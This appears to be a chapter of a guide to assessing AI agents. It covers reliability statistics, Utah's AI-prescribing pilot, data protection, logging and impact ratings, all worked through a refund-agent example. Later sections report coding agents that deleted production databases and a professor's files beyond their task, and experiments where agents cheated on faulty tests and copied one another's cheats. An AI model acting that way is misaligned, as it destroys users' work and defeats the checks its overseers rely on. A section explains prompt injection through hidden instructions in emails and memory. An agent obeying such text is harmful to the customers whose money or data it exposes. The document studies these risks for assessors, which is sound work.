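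Updates also complicate the rating, because TRLs 8 and 9 describe a system in its final form. An agent may never have one, since developers keep replacing models and changing harnesses. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, notes that success over repeated attempts predicts future success only if the configuration stays fixed. If the shop replaces its agent's model, the old trial no longer supports a rating of TRL 9. The shop need not start again from TRL 1, because the payment software and its limits are unchanged. It could test the new model on old requests, then in a short live trial.

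Wide use is also weak evidence of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that AI coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before it takes effect. Their popularity is therefore little evidence of how they would perform without a reviewer. The paper also mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

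### Success over repeated runs

A technology readiness level (TRL) includes no error rate, so the assessor has to measure reliability separately, and an average success rate is not enough. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times and both succeed half the time. The first always completes the same five tasks and always fails the others, while the second has an even chance on every task. An operator could give the first agent only the five tasks it can do, but could not rely on the second for any of them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that METR's time horizon does not distinguish such agents either.

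Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with this formula, where p is the agent's success rate on one task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The first agent averages 1 across the tasks and the second averages 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service. They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose considerably. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The study used only 26 of those tasks and one harness per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5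 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

Some later results are more encouraging. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, and its average estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row was 46.9%. If it had a 58.3% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries, so most of its successes must come from tasks it almost always completes. The older GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of runs but had only an 11.8% chance of 20 successes in a row, so reliability improved much more than average success between the two models.

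Other recent models are far less consistent. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the business tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 17.6%. That may suit a user who can check the result and try again, but not a shop where the model sends money on its first attempt. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks. In 30.6% of the model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

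The gap between average and repeated success can also be small. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that on a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% and completed 82% of tasks three times in a row.

Repeating the same task is not quite enough for the shop, because every customer's request is different. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a test that varied the records and values within each type of task. Agents using preset tools were tested with four models. With each model, the agent handled at least one case in 33% to 55% of the task types, but none handled all ten cases of any type. The shop should therefore test its agent on many different past requests, and repeat some of them to see whether the decision changes.

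The shop should also set the minimum acceptable result before it sees any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends adding runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose the shop asks an agent to reconcile a supplier's account, which takes 50 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of success is:

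0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or 61%

To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.98% of steps right, which means one error in roughly 5,000 steps. This calculation does not apply to the refund agent's ordinary refunds, because its 1% error rate is for whole decisions.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than 61%, and one that builds on an early mistake may get many later steps wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on programming tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Across all models, the share of runs with no failed step so far fell from 34.9% to 9.0% over the course of the task, while the share of individual steps passed fell from 40.7% to 27.8%. An assessor should therefore measure success on whole tasks where possible and use the formula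 only for a rough estimate.

### What a clean record can establish

A trial with no serious errors does not show that the error rate is zero. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Here n is the number of cases. For 100 cases, p is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. p is roughly 3 divided by n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases.

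The refund agent gets 1% of requests wrong, but it would still have a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake, and less than a 1% chance of handling 500 without one. These calculations assume that the requests are independent and resemble those the agent will handle later, and that the reviewers notice every error.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. The state widens the system's autonomy in stages. The table combines details from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and adds the autonomy level on the OECD's scale.

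| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | Low |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | High |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%, and every case with an escalation or side effect | High |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. After a severe adverse event, physicians must again approve every prescription.

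Autonomy rises from low to high in a single step after the first 100 patients, so the largest increase is based on the fewest patients. Moving to stage 3 reduces checking but does not change the autonomy level, because in stage 2 prescriptions already go out before a physician sees them.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 3%. That figure applies only to the system with two physicians checking it, since they can stop a harmful prescription before anyone uses it. The number of prescriptions they reject, and their reasons, would be better evidence of how the system might perform alone.

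The agreement target has similar limits. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Agreement is also not the same as correctness, as an earlier Utah pilot of Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions shows. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review, so the result depended partly on who reviewed the decisions. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review.

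A record of 500 patients with no serious events by the end of stage 2 would make a serious-event rate above about 0.6% unlikely. It would be good evidence against common problems that appear quickly, but not against rare ones or those that take longer to appear than the stage lasts. It would also apply only to similar patients and treatments. The pilot excludes minors, severe acne and oral drugs. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says he hopes to include patients from the age of 13. Extending the pilot to minors would need new evidence.

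Sampling in stage 3 can reveal a large change in quality but may miss a small number of mistakes. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the mistakes that sampling misses, but only if the patient notices a problem and reports it.

Fadul also said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can support TRL 6, while the pilot belongs at TRL 7 because it tests the system in real operation. The case for starting with only 100 supervised patients depends on the earlier tests and on how mild the treatments are, since 100 patients alone would be too few.

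Utah also changed how it counts cases in the Doctronic pilot. At first, the system could move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of approved drugs at 192, so an even spread would have meant fewer than two prescriptions per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance. This is a better rule, because success with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence of success with antidepressants.

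### High autonomy before and after maturity

Suppose the shop puts its refund agent into setup D, where the agent pays at once unless it refers the request to the clerk. The autonomy level for payments is high from the first day, but the shop needs different safeguards in a trial than in an established service.

Nobody knows the error rate during a two-week trial, so the shop should limit how much the agent can do. It could stop the trial after the agent has paid 100 refunds, have someone read every transcript, and keep enough staff to take over. Even if all 100 refunds were wrong, the shop would lose $4,000, as much as the established agent's mistakes could cost in an ordinary month. An immature system can therefore do less damage than a mature one if its trial is small enough. Limiting the number of cases works for refunds because each loss is small, but limiting a trial to 100 patients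 would not make a dangerous prescription acceptable.

Once the agent is established, the shop has a measured error rate and can review a sample. The main concerns then are that the error rate may change unnoticed and that the shop may be unable to manage without the agent. If the clerk has left, switching the agent off would leave more than 300 requests a day unanswered.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full production, and that these requirements should rise with autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. A TRL of 7 might therefore be enough for the refund agent in setup B, where the clerk approves each payment, but not in setup D at full volume.

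A rule that allowed only mature systems to act alone would be too strict, because no agent could gain experience of acting alone. The shop can get much of the evidence it needs from setup B, where the clerk's refusals show which bad refunds the agent would have paid. But setup B cannot show whether customers will make more false claims once they learn that nobody checks most claims. The shop would have to find that out in setup D, with a limit on the number of refunds.

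## Examining data practices

Even an agent that did well in a trial can make mistakes later if its data are wrong or out of date, so an assessor also has to examine the system's data practices.

The assessor should assess training data separately from data in use. Training data are what a developer used to build the model, while data in use are what the deployed system reads and stores as it works. The shop can describe its own order records, but it has to ask the model's developer what went into training. Nearly all of the OECD's questions about data apply to both kinds, except how often the data change, which matters mainly for data in use.

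### The OECD's questions

The OECD asks whether people, automated sensors or both collect the data. Sensors include cameras, thermometers and software that logs visits to a website. A regulator can use the answer to see where human judgement affected the data and whether the system monitors anyone, such as employees whose productivity it measures.

Provenance is where the data come from. The OECD distinguishes five kinds:

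| Provenance | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert input | Human knowledge turned into rules | The refund policy |
| Provided | Data that people knowingly give | A customer's email |
| Observed | Data from watching behaviour | Seconds spent on the returns page |
| Synthetic | Data that a computer generates, often by simulation | Invented orders for testing |
| Derived | Data worked out from other data | A score for how likely a claim is to be false |

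Provenance gives a regulator some idea of whether people know the data exist. Customers know they sent an email, but they may not know the shop timed their visit, and they probably haven't heard of the score, so they can hardly correct it.

Data can be static, updated from time to time, or delivered in real time. A product's batch number never changes, while a delivery status might change every night. The OECD links this distinction to accountability, because a system that keeps learning from new data may change its behaviour in unforeseen ways. How often the data is updated also shows how old a fact might be when an agent acts on it.

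The question about rights covers whether data is proprietary, public or personal, and the same data can be more than one of these. For example, a customer's purchase history is personal, and the shop may also treat it as a trade secret. A regulator learns from the answer which laws apply and who might object to how the data is used.

The OECD classifies personal data using five states of identifiability from an international standard. Identified data can be tied unambiguously to one person. Pseudonymised data replace names with aliases that only the organisation that assigned them can reasonably reverse. Unlinked pseudonymised data also use aliases, but even that organisation cannot reasonably reverse them. Anonymised data give reasonable confidence that nobody can identify a person from them, even by combining them with other data. Aggregated data contain only statistics about groups. These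 states help a regulator decide how much protection the data need, but removing names does not remove every risk. For example, a household that orders glucose test strips every month probably includes someone with diabetes, and a system can infer this from the purchases alone.

Data quality covers whether the data suit their purpose, represent the people affected, and are sufficient, complete and mostly free of errors. A regulator can use it to see where a system will be unreliable, and for whom. A model trained on a bookshop's refund requests may do badly with furniture refunds, whereas a delivery date missing from today's records affects one decision. Respondents to the OECD's consultation agreed even less about quality than about autonomy, so an assessor should record the evidence, such as the share of orders without a delivery date, instead of just rating the data "good".

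### What changes when a system acts

A credit-scoring system might receive the same few facts about every applicant, which an assessor can list in advance, whereas an agent chooses what to look up as it works. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one employee. A human assistant would have the same choice, but an agent can repeat a careless choice thousands of times a month. The AEPD concludes that the result depends on how the organisation designs the task and what instructions it gives.

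Agents also combine information from different sources. If a customer explains a late return by mentioning a hospital stay, and a shop's agent connects this with earlier orders of medical supplies, the shop is processing health data, which European law protects more strictly, without having intended to. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that agents may infer sensitive data even when their purpose does not involve any. The ICO wants organisations to check for this in advance and suggests that they could use technical measures to restrict such inferences.

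An agent often needs a password or its own account to act for someone. The AEPD warns that if these credentials give access to too many systems, an attacker who takes over the agent can move from one system to another. An agent that controls a user's screen needs no password for anything the user is already logged in to. The assessor's list of inherited permissions should therefore cover open sessions as well as logins.

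Some agents keep information from earlier sessions. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, distinguishes an agent's context from its memory. The context contains the messages and instructions for one task, and the system deletes it when the task ends, while the memory lasts from one task to the next. When several agents work together, each may have its own memory, so a user who deletes a sensitive file cannot easily tell whether every copy is gone. The copies may also contradict one another.

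The AEPD divides long-term memory into facts, past events and rules for doing tasks. A wrong fact about a customer may affect only that customer, but a wrong rule could affect everybody. If a customer-service agent stores past cases together, one customer might also be able to extract details of another's case by questioning the agent. To prevent this, an organisation can separate memory by task, case or user.

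Finally, an agent's actions create new data. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim and saves a note that the customer makes false claims. It may refuse the next claim because of the note and save another note that seems to confirm the first. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the agent had drawn on many sources and added its own inferences, the company might struggle to find the original error, let alone correct everything that followed from it.

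### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and it may mistake one for the other. Someone can therefore put instructions for an agent into an email, document or web page, sometimes in a form people cannot see. If the agent saves the text in its memory, it may keep following those instructions in later sessions.

The AEPD suggests the "Rule of 2", a rule of thumb from cybersecurity, as a starting point. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

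- It processes input that the organisation does not control.
- It has access to sensitive information.
- It takes actions automatically.

In setup A, the refund agent reads customers' emails and can access their orders, but it only drafts decisions, so it passes as long as the clerk also sends the messages. Setup B might fail even though the clerk approves every payment, because an agent that sends messages freely could reveal a customer's details. Saving a note also counts as an action, since it changes what the agent will do later. In setup D, the agent has all three properties for most requests.

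Applied strictly, the rule would forbid almost any customer-service agent that acts alone, since such an agent has to read messages and look up accounts. The AEPD describes the rule as a minimum focused on security. A shop that wanted to keep setup D could limit the damage. Its software could let the agent open only the orders of the customer who wrote, and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. A deceived agent might then pay an undeserved refund, but it could not send the money to a stranger or reveal someone else's order.

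### What data protection authorities expect

European authorities mostly apply existing principles to agents. Some of their publications are provisional. For example, Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO's report is explicitly not guidance.

**Purpose.** An organisation must say why it uses personal data. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. If a shop gave its agent's purpose as "customer service", almost any lookup would be permitted, whereas an assessor could check each lookup against "deciding refund requests". If the shop later wanted to use customers' emails to predict what they might buy, it would need a legal basis for the new use, and the AEPD would expect it to tell customers first.

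The ICO says that organisations should not give agents information "just because it might be useful in the future". Its examples of poorly built systems include agents connected to databases they do not need. The people it consulted disagreed about how much access to allow. Some would widen it gradually as an agent proved reliable, while others preferred wider access from the start because context improves results. The shop could test whether its agent needs customers' browsing history by running old requests with and without it and checking whether the history improves the decisions.

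The AEPD would apply the same test to each step of a task. Software that checks the grammar of an email does not need the recipient's name, and software that sends the email does not need to analyse its content.

The AEPD recommends separate retention periods for different categories of data, automatic expiry of unused memories, and an option to switch off long-term memory for some tasks. The organisation must also be able to find a person's data in the agent's memory and logs if that person asks for a copy, a correction or deletion. CIANum points out that people may not know which agent collected their data or whom to ask.

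**Responsibility.** The agent is never responsible. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop would be the controller for refunds, and a company that ran the model for it would normally be a processor. The AEPD suggests assigning the other roles as if a person did the job. It also warns against putting all the blame for failures on whoever supervises the agent. The clerk in setup B is responsible for careless approvals, but not for the shop's decision to give the agent too much access.

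A processor that reuses the data can blur these roles and turn data in use into training data. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, but committed not to after the commission objected. People who write to an agent's user may not know that the agent exists, so they have little chance to object. The shop should check that its contract forbids training on customers' emails, which may also mention other people, such as a neighbour who took in a parcel.

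More guidance and enforcement are likely. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that the Irish Data Protection Commission expects more cases involving agents. In its annual report, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, promised joint guidelines with the European Commission for 2026 on how data protection law fits with the AI Act (EDPB, 2026).

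Some lawyers doubt that the existing principles are enough. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents challenge the law's assumptions about consent, about limited purposes, and about the line between personal and other data. The AEPD replies in effect that an agent need not process more data than the employee it replaces, if it uses the same services in the same way. This is convincing for the refund agent, whose purpose the shop can state in a sentence, but less convincing for a personal assistant that reads all of someone's messages to do tasks its user has not thought of yet.

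### A data sheet for the refund agent

The assessor can collect the answers in a data sheet. This one covers the refund agent's data in use:

| Data | Provenance | Updated | Who else receives them | How long the shop keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order history | Provided by customers, observed by delivery scanners | Every night | The model's provider | Six years |
| Customer emails | Provided by customers | Never, once received | The model's provider | 60 days |
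| Payment details | Provided at checkout | In real time | The payment company | The agent sees only a reference number |
| Stored notes | Derived by the agent | Whenever the agent saves one | The model's provider | No limit |
| Logs | Observed by the shop's software | In real time | Nobody | No limit |

The sheet should also have a line for the model's training data, even if the answer is "unknown".

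The completed sheet shows that the shop deletes customers' emails after 60 days but keeps the full text of the agent's replies in its logs indefinitely, even though those replies may repeat what the customers wrote. The agent's notes have no time limit either. Because saving a note leaves no record in the log, the shop may be unable to find out which email led to it.

The same access can have very different consequences in setups A and D:

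| Access | Setup A: the agent drafts | Setup D: the agent acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Day-old order records | The clerk can look for an earlier refund before paying | The agent may pay twice |
| A wrong note about a customer | The clerk can question an unfair draft | The agent may refuse the customer repeatedly |
| An email with hidden instructions | The clerk may receive a misleading draft | The agent may pay or reveal information |

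Suppose 30 of the agent's 100 monthly mistakes are second refunds for the same parcel, caused by the nightly update. In setup D, if the agent refers one request in ten to the clerk and chooses no better than chance, about 27 of these refunds go out unchecked each month. They cost the shop $1,080. A live connection to the refund records would prevent them without changing the model or its autonomy level.

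Some data risks are the same however autonomously an agent acts. The model's provider receives the same emails whether the agent drafts a decision or carries it out, so sharing data requires care even when the agent has little autonomy.

### Logging and privacy

People cannot oversee an agent without records of what it did, but those records often contain personal data. The AEPD treats logs both as a safeguard, because they let an organisation trace and explain decisions, and as a risk, because someone may leak them, reuse them or build profiles from them. To reproduce a decision exactly, the shop would have to keep the agent's inputs, the intermediate data and the model's settings, and therefore almost everything the agent had read.

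The case for detailed logs is stronger in setup D than in setup A, where the clerk sees every decision and can explain it later. In D, nobody sees most decisions when the agent makes them, so the log may be the only way to find out why the agent refused a customer.

The shop can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. If customers have 60 days to dispute a decision, it could keep full transcripts for that long, or about 20,000 at any time. After that, it could keep only the date, amount, policy rule, outcome and software version, with an alias in place of the customer's name. But engineers who discovered a fault after six months could then count the affected decisions and might not be able to reconstruct them. The shop could keep transcripts of open disputes for longer, along with a small sample of other transcripts with personal details removed.

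Aliases do not make the transcripts anonymous, because the shop can still match an alias to a customer and the text of an email may contain a name or address. The AEPD also recommends limiting what each component stores. For example, the model's provider could record only the source and type of each request, while the shop keeps the content in its own log.

Keeping logs also means monitoring employees. In setup B, the time between a proposal and an approval can show that the clerk is approving refunds without reading them, but it also measures how fast the clerk works. Larger organisations can report such figures for a whole team, but this shop has only one clerk, so an average would be that clerk's own figure. The shop should tell the clerk what it records and why, and use the approval times only to check whether the oversight works.

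## Estimating the consequences of the system's actions

An agent's autonomy, maturity and data practices affect how likely it is to make a mistake that nobody stops in time, but they do not show how much harm the mistake would do. An assessor can rate the possible harm on a scale, which helps a regulator compare very different systems, or estimate it in money, which helps a shop see where its losses come from.

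### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy by combining an agent's causal impact with the type of environment it acts in. An agent that can only observe has no impact. Constrained impact is local, temporary and limited, while intermediate impact is substantial and lasting. An agent with comprehensive impact comes close to controlling its whole environment.

An agent's environment can be mediated, simulated or physical. An agent can affect a mediated environment only through people. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly, and the results may be permanent.

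| Environment | No impact (only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Among agents that have some impact, each step down or to the right adds one level. An agent with complete control of a simulated city therefore gets E.3, the same as a robot with limited control in a real warehouse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as a rough guide and accept that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

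They combine efficacy and autonomy with two other ratings to give each system a profile. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for a system with no goal, to GC.5, for a system that can generate its own goals without limit. Generality runs from G.0, for a system that cannot do any task, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
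|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The Waymo car has the highest efficacy because it carries passengers among other vehicles, and people can rarely reverse what it does. It is less general than ChatGPT-3.5, so generality is a poor guide to the harm a system can do. The language models in the table are old, but the profiles still show how the ratings work.

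AlphaGo's rating shows how much a rating depends on the assessor's judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it E.1, for constrained impact, because it cannot change the rules of Go, though they also credit it with complete mastery of the game. An assessor who counted mastery as comprehensive impact would rate AlphaGo E.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

### An agent that moves money

In setups A and B, the clerk has to act before the refund agent's payment can reach the customer's bank account, so the environment is mediated. Combined with constrained impact, this gives E.2. In setups C and D, the agent can pay without the clerk, and none of the three environments fits. The environment is not simulated because the money is real, not mediated because no person has to act, and not physical because the agent does not touch any objects.

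The financial adviser that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to introduce efficacy has the same problem, since it executes trades by itself. They would probably apply the mediated category broadly, since they describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet's environment as mainly mediated even though the model can also operate other software directly.

No single set of levels would suit a fourth row for accounts, files and software that an agent changes directly, because the row would cover both deleting a draft email and emptying a pension fund. It is better to judge such changes by the three features Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to distinguish environments: whether changes persist, whether people can reverse them, and how they affect others. A $40 refund persists in the bank's records, but the shop may be able to recall it and can bear the loss if not. A trade worth millions also persists, may be impossible to reverse,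 and could ruin a client. The levels in the mediated row seem about right for the refund, and those in the physical row for the trade.

The matrix also overlaps with autonomy. Removing the clerk from setup B would raise the agent's autonomy, and it could also raise the agent's efficacy because the environment would no longer be mediated. An assessor who added the two scores would count the clerk's absence twice.

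### Autonomy against impact

CSET's grid avoids both problems. Aiken crosses the three autonomy levels (perception, decision and action) with three levels of impact:

| Impact | What the system's output could lead to |
|---|---|
| High | Death, or serious risk to national security, civil rights or an organisation's functions |
| Medium | A risk that people can mitigate, to network security, someone's livelihood or an organisation's functions |
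| Low | Little or no risk |

AlphaGo Zero and a missile defence system both act by themselves, but AlphaGo Zero has low impact and the missile defence system has high impact. Aiken concludes that AlphaGo Zero needs little governance, so regulators can concentrate on other systems. The grid also applies to systems that handle money, because it does not distinguish between types of environment.

The impact level depends on which mistake the assessor considers. One wrong refund poses almost no risk to the shop, so its impact is low. A fault that pays out refunds for a whole weekend could threaten the business, so its impact is at least medium. The grid covers what an output "could lead to", but not how likely that is.

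The grid barely covers reversibility. The policymakers and experts whom CSET consulted wanted the impact rating to reflect whether people could reverse a decision, but the final levels cover this only through the idea of a risk that people can mitigate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions to their matrix. An assessor can record all three for each action.

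The record should show how reversible an action is, including how long the shop has to undo it, what that costs and who has to cooperate. If the shop could recover half of its wrong refunds, and each attempt took $2 of staff time, a wrong refund would cost $22 on average instead of $40. The shop would still need the bank's help, and it could not try until somebody noticed the mistake. Customers who use their own agents may have less protection. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal position as murky when an AI agent makes a mistaken purchase.

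Speed determines how much an agent can do before anyone reacts. The refund agent handles about 14 requests an hour, so even if it got every one wrong, the shop would lose about $560 an hour. Other agents are far quicker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code erased 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 450 a second, which is too fast for anyone to veto the deletions one at a time.

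Scale is the number of people or organisations that one fault can affect. A mistake in the shop's refund policy affects only that shop's customers, but if 1,000 shops rented the same agent, a faulty update from its developer could affect all 1,000 shops on the same day.

### Expected monthly loss

For an action that happens often, an assessor can estimate the average loss with a formula:

expected loss = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per error

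If nobody catches any of the refund agent's mistakes, this gives:

10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × $40 = $4,000

If clerks catch 80% of the mistakes before the money goes out, the share not caught is 0.2, and the loss falls to $800. The $800 does not include the cost of the clerks' time.

The 80% applies only to decisions that a clerk sees, so the four setups have different losses even though the agent makes the same mistakes in each. In setup C, the clerk is at the desk for about 27% of requests. In setup D, the clerk sees one request in ten, and the table is based on the assumption that the agent chooses those requests no better than chance.

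| Setup | Errors the clerk sees | Errors the clerk catches | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 80 | $800 |
| C | About 27 | About 21 | About $3,140 |
| D | 10 | 8 | $3,680 |

Setup C costs the shop nearly as much as setup D, although C's autonomy level for refunds is rated only medium. Most of the cost difference between B and C comes from the clerk's working hours.

In these figures, every mistake is a refund that the shop should not have paid. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop saves $40 and the customer loses it. An assessor who counted only the shop's losses would give an excellent rating to an agent that refused every refund. The formula therefore needs a separate line for each group that is harmed and each type of action. Some harms, such as an insulting message or a disclosed medical condition, are hard to express in dollars, and the assessor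 should describe them instead of inventing a dollar amount.

### What the average hides

Suppose a fault causes setup D to issue 1,500 wrong refunds between Friday evening and Monday morning. At $40 each, they cost $60,000, as much as 15 ordinary months with no checks. The shop receives only about 900 requests in that time, so some refunds must be duplicates or go to people who never asked for one. A badly handled retry could cause this. The number of mistakes can therefore exceed the usual number of requests.

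If such a fault occurred once in ten years, it would raise the average monthly loss by only $500, from $3,680 to $4,180. That increase might not worry the owner, but a small shop might be unable to find $60,000 in one week.

The formula gives the right average whether or not mistakes are independent, but the range around the average depends heavily on this. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number of mistakes typically varies from month to month, is:

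standard deviation = √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)]

Here n is the number of decisions, p is the error rate, and r is the correlation between mistakes. The correlation is 0 if the mistakes are independent, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. With 10,000 decisions, a 1% error rate and independent mistakes, the standard deviation is about 10. Nearly all months would then have between 80 and 120 mistakes, and 1,500 would be practically impossible. If r were 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 100, as large as the average number of mistakes.

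A human refund team makes many largely unrelated mistakes, because one clerk is tired and another misreads a date. An agent applies the same model, instructions and data to every request, so a single cause can affect thousands of decisions. The assessor should therefore report both the average loss and the largest loss that could build up before somebody notices and stops the agent. For setup D, the largest loss depends on whether anyone gets an alert at the weekend.

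Agents can also pass bad behaviour to one another. Vaid's experiments on cheating in teams showed how readily agents copy an accepted cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. Each agent could see six neighbours' work from the previous round. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network.

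Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents kept silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. If each had cheated independently with a probability of 2%, about four would have cheated. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

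The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the influence of neighbours. All the agents in a network faced the same problem, and if its test was easy to cheat on, an agent and its neighbours might all have cheated for that reason. Seeing honest agents fail also led some agents to cheat. But in a separate experiment with no cheater and no earlier work to see, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated, so the spread of cheating is unlikely to be a coincidence.

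When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. These agents all used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The experiments do not give a rate that a shop could put into the formula for refunds, but they are a good reason not to assume that ten agents sharing notes will fail independently.

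### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Incidents with real agents show how the damage depends on an agent's permissions and on whether its actions can be reversed. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database in 2025 had instructions not to, but it had the access to do it. In a similar but better documented case in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor and had misinterpreted a routine task. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

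TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports the founder's explanation of how the agent erased a live database that nobody had asked it to touch. The agent used an access token whose broad permissions covered the live environment as well as the test one. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

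PocketOS could not undo the deletion by itself, but Railway also kept disaster backups and could restore the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive talking to PocketOS's founder. Tom's Hardware (2026) adds that the recovery was apparently complete and that Railway extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The founder wanted a stronger safeguard, a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent".

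In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Claude deleted Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Its permission to edit files had in practice included permission to delete them. Baude recovered the files only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

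Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a less certain case with a worse outcome, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

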